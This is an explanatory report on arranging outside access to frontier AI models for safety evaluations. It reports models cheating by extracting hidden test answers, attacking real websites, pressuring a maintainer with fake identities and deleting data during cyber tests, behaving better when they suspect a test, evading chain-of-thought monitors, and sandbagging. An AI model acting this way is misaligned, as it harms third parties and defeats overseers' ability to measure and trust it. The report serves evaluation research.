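# How access for AI safety evaluations is arranged: the competing interests of developers, evaluators, auditors and governments

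## What does access mean in a safety evaluation, and who has a stake in it?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, or tends to behave badly, for instance by deceiving its users. The companies that train the most capable models run these tests themselves, and several also bring in outsiders before a release. "Access" means everything a company gives the outsiders for this work, including a connection to the model, perhaps special versions of it, documents, time, and permission to publish.

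GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched on June 26, 2026, is a typical case. Before the launch, OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, test the model through an API, an interface that lets METR's software send prompts and receive answers. METR (2026) got the final model, a variant it calls "railfree" (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR's programming tasks had hidden scoring tests and answers, which the model tried to uncover. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected result. METR usually measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol scored about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure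 robust. METR published its results on launch day, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. OpenAI began the release with a limited preview for a few trusted partners because the US government asked it to, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

### The four parties

The developer is the company that trains the model and controls the access everyone else needs. Its most valuable possession is the weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever has them can run the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI supported by Google, itself a developer, lists what developers fear from giving outsiders access: leaked trade secrets, reverse engineering, tampering, and theft by criminals or states. Developers also have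 release dates to keep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates a conflict of interest, because the company that competes on speed and market position also judges whether its own model is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Developers do have reasons to let outsiders in, since an outsider may find a fault before it becomes a costly incident, and large customers may trust an outsider's assessment more than the developer's.

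Evaluators are outside organisations that test what a model can do or tends to do. Examples include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. Evaluators want a model that shows its full abilities and tests that nobody can game, because otherwise they may miss a dangerous ability, which is called a false negative. They also depend on the developer's goodwill. METR takes no payment for this work, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied it with access and with tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats and, more fundamentally, that developers decide who gets access and on what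 terms.

An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Much of what an auditor wants can't be obtained by prompting the model, including training records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary testing agreements with developers and, since 2025, a mandate centred on national security. These institutes can draw on secret knowledge of threats, and the states they work for can pass laws.

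### Evaluations and audits

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, though many people use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used for a training run. An audit, which can use both, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party. It provides assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

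A team that finds that a model cannot write working malware has evaluated the model but has not audited its developer, which might be running a stronger version in-house or might have left a promised safeguard switched off. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies "audit" to structured evaluations of models in general, so its arguments about auditors mostly concern the people Brundage and colleagues would call evaluators.

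METR objected when outsiders began to describe its early work as auditing. In early 2023, when it was ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for what *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) calls autonomous replication and adaptation, an ability that would let a system acquire computing power and spread copies of itself beyond human control. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. The researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, although popular retellings say the model devised the plan alone. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would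 need more experiments, because ARC had tested several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one released, and had been unable to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). METR said the tests were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release, and it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Access has since widened. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

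### How deep a tester can reach

Testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, which limited the depth of their access, meaning how far into the model's workings they could reach. Casper and colleagues borrowed their terms for depth from software testing and sorted the kinds of access by the techniques each one permits.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The tester can run a set of test questions, write hostile prompts by hand, have a program search for better ones by trial and error, or try attacks that worked on another model, but can't study the system's parts separately. If a request for a toxin recipe fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter around the model blocked the answer.

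Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token or the activity of some neurons. Token probabilities make it much easier to search for adversarial prompts. The model may refuse two prompts even though one made the forbidden answer far more likely, and a tester who can see this difference knows which prompt to develop further.

White-box access means that a tester has the model's weights, architecture and activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input), and the right to fine-tune it. The tester can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards a chosen output. The tester can also alter the activations directly, search the network for representations of concepts such as lying, or train the model a little to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. This access alarms developers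 because it also lets the tester copy the model.

De facto white-box access is meant to let testers run white-box analyses through a controlled interface, without being able to copy the model's weights. According to a table by Casper and colleagues, it permits every other technique that white-box access does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited and are faithful to how it behaves in practice. The second reason seems weaker now than it did in 2024, because METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

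### Six choices

Depth of access gets most of the attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names it as a central difficulty of outside assessment, in a field with little consensus on protocols, scope or disclosure. But after settling on a depth, a developer still has five decisions to make, and a poor choice in any of them can spoil a test.

Access depends partly on which version of the model the evaluator can test. Testing can start early on a checkpoint, a copy saved at some point in training, but the released model may differ from it, as happened to ARC with GPT-4. A helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse, lets a tester see whether the model is able to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. A tester who gets only refusals from the customer version learns something about its safeguards but very little about the model's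 underlying ability.

Developers decide separately how much information to share about a model and how much access to give to the model itself. Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box access". In their scheme, no depth of access to the model can replace it, because a tester with the full weights still cannot check how the developer chose the data. The information a developer supplies can also be the main thing under review. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had shared the unredacted text for that review.

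The time evaluators get with a model varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious weaknesses with existing tools but cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

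Access also depends on where evaluators work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months, are a recent attempt to change that. METR's post on Sol gives a reason to want them. If later models show fewer signs of misconduct, training may have improved them, or they may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to determine which in a traditional pre-release test, because that would take deep access to internal systems.

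The last element of access is the right to publish. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its post on Sol only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

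### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because evaluators, companies and regulators had no common way to describe access. Their taxonomy has three dimensions: model access (which covers depth and version), model information, and time. Where evaluators work and whether they may publish are not separate dimensions. The paper mentions on-site work and non-disclosure agreements only as ways to protect secrets.

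They surveyed public evaluation reports, standards and research literature, consulted experts, and then grouped the options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below. In the table, "chain of thought" means the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

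| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
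| Training data | Excluded topics; dual-use topics; the document that sets out intended behaviour; areas covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets; how staff selected and cleaned them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; settings for running the model | Design of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
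| Safeguards | A list, with the filters' design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates; new models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability; releases that hinge on the result; cases where privacy-preserving tools make white-box work safe |

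The paper also matches the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, though it acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. It considers AL2 clearly within developers' reach today. AL3 is more speculative because, according to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

The paper's text describes AL1 as offering "minimal time", too little to repeat or design tests, but its table requires at least 20 business days for AL1, the same as for AL2. AL1 also includes more information about safeguards than the label "minimal information" suggests, because evaluators are expected under the EU Code to judge how well a developer's safeguards work. The paper suggests that a developer short of time could partly compensate with deeper access, because token probabilities give statistically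 firmer results from fewer samples, but it also warns that the dimensions of access do not really substitute for one another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the complete training data. I think both claims can be true if the shortage of time is mild and the evaluator is not looking for a backdoor.

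Even with defined levels, two people can describe the same access differently. Charnock and colleagues' January paper places the chain of thought at AL1 (black-box) and fine-tuning on custom data at AL2 (grey-box), whereas Casper and colleagues had earlier counted fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Hurel and colleagues' May paper adopts the three levels but moves the raw chain of thought up to AL2. METR's work on Sol used an API connection, a "railfree" variant and raw reasoning, so it counts as black-box testing under the January paper and as partly grey-box testing under the May paper.

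## What do developers stand to lose by opening a model to outsiders?

A developer that lets outsiders test its model risks five kinds of loss. Someone may steal the weights. A rival may copy the model's behaviour by training its own model on the outputs. Training methods may leak, and so may customers' data or legally privileged papers. The model may also harm somebody during the test. Outside testing can delay a release too, but that loss is temporary, unlike most leaks of secrets.

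Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some of them from developers, about the security risks of outside testing. They identified seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended. They also judged how much each type of access adds to each risk. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest and plain prompting as among the least risky, but found some risk in every type.

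They call these ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real-world examples involve criminals, competitors, employees and careless contractors, but none shows an evaluator stealing from a developer. The examples therefore give little idea of how likely such theft is, and the developers' case rests mostly on how large and permanent the losses would be.

### Stolen weights and copied behaviour

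For most developers, the weights would be the worst thing to lose, because a thief could leave out the developer's filters, train away the model's refusals and pass on copies. The developer couldn't cut off the thief's access as it can by cancelling an API key. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the software and weights of its Llama model, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count states among the attackers that could threaten remote evaluations, so a developer has to consider attackers far better equipped than the evaluator it invited.

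The fear that model weights will be stolen is mainly a reason to refuse white-box access, since an evaluator who works through an API never holds the weights. Secure enclaves, which keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner, are one attempt to reduce that fear.

Outsiders can also extract parts of a model through an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public API for under $20. They did not recover the rest of either model.

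A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

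None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic based the attribution on its own analysis of account data, with some corroboration from other companies. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

The accounts belonged to supposed customers, so the episode is not evidence that evaluators copy models. But an evaluator with the raw chain of thought already has what DeepSeek and Moonshot were apparently after. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also says security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has tightened its checks on them, so honest researchers may now have to prove more to get access.

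### How much data leaves during a test

A rough calculation with invented figures helps separate the danger of losing a model's weights from the danger of losing its behaviour. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and an evaluator's tests produce 100 million tokens of output. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, 17 bits are enough to record each choice. Suppose the evaluator also wants the activations of a single layer, which has 16,384 two-byte values per token.

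| What leaves (invented figures) | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 trillion × 1 byte | 1 TB |
| The answers | 100 million × 17 bits | about 0.2 GB |
| One layer's activations for the same tokens | 100 million × 16,384 × 2 bytes | about 3.3 TB |

The weights are about 4,700 times as large as the answers. Even if a thief could encode the weights in the model's replies, stealing them would take about 470 billion tokens. The answers can therefore leak the model's behaviour but not the whole model, and a developer could cap outgoing data far below a terabyte without disrupting a black-box test of this size.

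The cap on outgoing data stops working once the evaluator wants the model's internal signals. One layer's activations take up more space than the weights, passing one terabyte after about 30 million tokens. A limit high enough to let the activations out would also let the weights out, so the developer also needs rules about what kind of data may leave. For example, it could let the evaluator analyse the activations on the developer's own machines and take away only the results, perhaps one score per prompt.

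However, the volume of output is a poor guide to its value. Anthropic attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 million tokens, not much more than in the hypothetical evaluation. A cap high enough to allow an ordinary evaluation would therefore hardly slow a small distillation campaign. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by its pattern, in which huge numbers of similar prompts target one narrow skill, but a large evaluation of hacking ability, for example, could look much the same.

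Contracts have to provide some of the protection. Hurel and colleagues suggest banning evaluators from collecting outputs in a form suited to distillation and setting rules for how they store and destroy transcripts. I expect some disagreement over the transcript rules, because an evaluator who has destroyed the transcripts can't easily defend a disputed finding.

### Training methods and confidential records

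Knowledge of how a developer trains its models may be more valuable to a competitor than a copy of one model, since the competitor can apply that knowledge to everything it builds next. METR seems to agree, as it puts information about architectures and training processes in the most sensitive of its four categories for the data it holds, along with release dates and internal incidents. It puts keys to unreleased models one category lower.

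Hurel and colleagues likewise see a high risk that someone with access to training data could reconstruct a model's abilities. Their evidence comes from incidents that didn't involve evaluations. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. A contractor working for Anthropic left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a publicly accessible folder, though nobody has shown that anyone misused it.

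Auditors may ask for this information. Embedded evaluators may see it even if they don't need it, and developers worry that these evaluators will later take it to a rival.

Letting outsiders read records of a model's use, and not just test the model, can expose customer data. People put contracts, source code and medical details into their prompts, and the developer has usually promised to protect this information. In some legal systems, a company that shows an outsider legally privileged papers, mainly communications with its lawyers, can also lose the right to withhold them from a court, even if the outsider keeps them secret. A developer with nothing to hide from the evaluator may therefore still refuse to hand over an incident file.

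I know of no public case in which an evaluation exposed either kind of material. The closest example in Hurel and colleagues' paper is a 2025 theft from users of Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. The thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce databases and copied large volumes of customer data. A developer that gave an evaluator standing access to its logs would face a similar risk, because anyone who stole the evaluator's credentials could read the logs too.

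### The evaluator as a target

Even an honest evaluator can have a developer's secrets stolen from it. METR is an attractive target because it works with several developers and sometimes holds keys to models that no one else outside the developer can use.

METR's protections, as it described them in February 2026, go well beyond a non-disclosure agreement. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, because even confirming that METR lacks access to one model can help outsiders work out which others it has. Most of METR's services accept logins only from approved devices, and outside experts advise it on security. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security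 controls.

METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March an attacker stole one of its keys for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key was on a personal cloud server where a METR researcher was running AI agents, and a fault in the researcher's app had silently disabled the login check. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR's own evaluations use so many tokens and produce so many strange errors. A developer had also donated the credits, so METR had no budget to run out.

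In May a second group, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain only results from public models but also held some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had interacted with the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

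METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, and an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. I find the May incident more worrying for developers, because sensitive outputs were accessible and METR learned of the flaw from a stranger. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending. The incidents did not end its access to unreleased models. According to METR's *Updates*, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

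Giving other partners access can also create security risks. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group was using Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. At the time, only selected partners were meant to have access to the model. Nothing in the article suggests that the vendor was an evaluator.

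### Harm during a test

In their May paper, Hurel and colleagues mentioned models that misbehave without being instructed to, but they focused on attacks and mistakes by people. Within three months, models under test had acted against real people and organisations.

Cyber evaluators often work with models whose safeguards the developer has reduced. In late July 2026, AISI was testing seven such models on simulated networks that they had to break into. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

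AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

AISI had given the models internet access and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. The models did not break out of AISI's sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from its other systems. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security team noticing odd traffic on July 28. OpenAI, which developed one of the models, says AISI informed it on August 3, six days after the discovery (OpenAI, 2026).

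Irregular's tests were supposed to run in isolation, and the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because it happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, paused the evaluations and began repairs.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases a day later. It had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in test environments run by its partner Irregular, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in an evaluation Irregular had built. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. In another, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5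 had published.

These cases are uncomfortable for a developer because news coverage of the evaluator's mistake focuses on the developer. The IntelliNews headline names Anthropic and Claude, while Irregular, the evaluator, is mentioned only in the body of the article.

Soon after the incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones too. By August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the external tests had resumed under new conditions. Anyone who tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment connects only to the model, and evaluators must check this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, state the permitted targets in the prompt, and monitor each run live so they can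 stop a model that goes too far.

Tests that need the open internet now depend on whether Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its task. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. AISI has also tightened its rules and will require a justification each time a test needs internet access.

Some of these conditions will make tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. But one of Anthropic's conditions would require more access. It wants evaluators to monitor the model's thinking as well as its actions, which they can do only if the developer lets them see that thinking.

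### Developers run test environments too

Evaluators can reply, with good evidence, that these incidents came from badly built or poorly monitored test environments, which developers have too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. That case led to an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI treats it as separate from the incidents at its outside testers.

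Anthropic's four cases can't be blamed entirely on the evaluator either. A partner had built the evaluations, but Anthropic regularly runs them before a release. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards. When it searched its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had exploited several faults in its own sandboxes, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

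A developer that shut out every evaluator would still need to know how well its model can hack, so it would have to run the same dangerous tests itself. I think this largely rebuts the argument for refusing access because a test could cause harm, and it supports strict conditions on both developers and evaluators. Anthropic says it also follows its new practices internally.

The reply is a much weaker answer to the fear of theft and leaks. Every additional evaluator brings staff, laptops and cloud accounts that the developer doesn't control, and the developer's own excellent security doesn't protect the model if a partner leaves a key on a personal server. The risk grows with the depth of access and the number of organisations that have it, so developers have a reason to prefer a few well-protected evaluators over many.

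Anthropic has nevertheless responded to the incidents by giving one outsider, METR, more access. METR is to investigate all four cases under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

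## What do evaluators miss when they can only send prompts?

Each deeper kind of access adds to a developer's risk, but Casper and colleagues argue that it also lets evaluators learn things they would not learn from prompts alone. A tester who only sends prompts can prove that a model has a flaw by producing an example. Proving that the model lacks a flaw is much harder, because the tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and chooses them by guessing what might go wrong. The tester can ask the model to explain its behaviour, but models' explanations tend not to match the reasoning behind their answers.

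Testing a model with prompts can miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 prompts and the model misbehaves on none of them. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.03%, which could still mean up to about 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations. Even this conclusion assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of real use and that the model treats them like real use.

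Models increasingly break the second assumption. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume models can tell a test from real use, and that this distorts every black-box result. Some of its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. The researchers measured how often o3 acted covertly, then edited its reasoning and let it continue. The rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

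The experiment shows that suspecting a test made o3 behave better, though not how often o3 acts covertly in real use. An evaluator who saw only o3's answers could not have found this out. However, the researchers only needed to edit o3's reasoning, which requires far less than the white-box access in the title of Apollo Research's article. Apollo Research also has an interest in better access because it tests models for developers, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there.

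### Why the model acted

A model that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it or decided to ignore it, and its actions can look the same either way. Reading its chain of thought can help an evaluator tell which happened. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, on simulated hacking tasks with limits on what it could attack. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software projects, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits before exceeding them. But Astra exceeded them much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so unclear instructions probably contributed.

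Evaluators who cannot read a model's chain of thought have to leave out some tests. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models through ordinary developer APIs, with some filters relaxed. Anthropic could not use any evaluation that depends on a model's private reasoning (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). It judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but it could not read o3's reasoning to check whether the model was behaving well because it suspected it was being tested.

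The same exercise shows that evaluators can discover a lot with prompts alone, without access to a model's activations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with drug recipes, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks, and in most cases a simple, direct request was enough.

All of this assumes that the chain of thought is good evidence, which became harder to assume during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their reasoning text. OpenAI found this reassuring because such models would have trouble hiding a plan from somebody who reads that text.

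Astra has much more control over its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks came with no reasoning text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing the change as a "substantial decrease".

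OpenAI says in Astra's system card that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The tests therefore show that Astra can evade a monitor, but they are weak evidence that it tends to do so without being instructed to.

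The trend probably extends beyond Astra. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) track how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call these indicators imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

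Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes text through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes a word. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

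These changes weaken harmless-looking reasoning as evidence much more than they weaken incriminating reasoning. If a model writes that a target is off limits and then attacks it, the evaluator has learned something important, even if the model could have hidden that reasoning. But the evaluator now has less reason to believe reasoning that looks harmless. Evaluators still need the raw text, partly because they can't judge how far to trust a model's reasoning without comparing it with what the model does. However, a developer that fears distillation takes the same risk as before by sharing the text, while the evaluator gets less assurance from it.

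### Abilities that a model does not show

A model can have a dangerous ability and still fail a test for it. The testing software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused the task or stopped with most of its token budget unused. Elicitation is the effort to remove such causes of failure, so that the score reflects what a determined user could get the model to do.

Helpful-only models let evaluators test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the customer version of a model answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. With the outside filters switched off it answers 20, and a helpful-only version answers 70. The filters then account for 15 of the missing answers and the model's own refusals for 50. The model may be unable to answer the last 30, or the evaluator may not be skilled enough to elicit the answers.

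The score of 70 matters even if the developer never releases the helpful-only version. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, and so could some customers if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

Helpful-only models are also useful as testing tools. In Anthropic's exchange with OpenAI, Bowman and colleagues used an automated tester powered by a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 to see how OpenAI's models would behave in thousands of simulated conversations.

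A helpful-only model may still underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by UK AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored well below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three models were benign, though two had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

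| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | Reading transcripts, prompting, analysing activations | Fine-tuning as well |
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | Oak | Cedar |
| Benign models wrongly suspected | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After phase one, the blue team was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. It suspected all three benign models, including a copy of a small, trusted model with extra layers that made it look larger.

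In phase two, the team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct worked example from a test, and its score jumped. The same happened on other tests, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team had rightly suspected Oak earlier, but it ran out of time before it could train Oak on the only test where Oak underperformed, and it cleared the model. According to later analysis, that training run would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

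Oak's result also shows why a fine-tuned score is an upper estimate. The password raised Oak's score on that test by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. Benign models sometimes improved too. At tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached almost 100% after training on one good game, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves.

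Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a decision about release, which depends mainly on the most the model could do. But removing it by fine-tuning requires a correct example, which may not exist for an open-ended task such as original research. Using an example written by a different model can also disrupt how a reasoning model works.

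The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved. An evaluator with a helpful-only model may therefore still need permission to fine-tune.

The game is a poor comparison of black-box and white-box access, because the blue team had the models' weights from the start. In phase two the team had more time as well as more access, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the better result. The game had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is too small a sample to calculate a reliable detection rate.

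The red team also trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had to work out when to sandbag could reveal the sandbagging in its chain of thought, or it could resist fine-tuning better than these two did. In an easier trial game, in which the red team made little effort, the blue team used only transcripts and prompts. It identified one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones.

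### Signs inside the model

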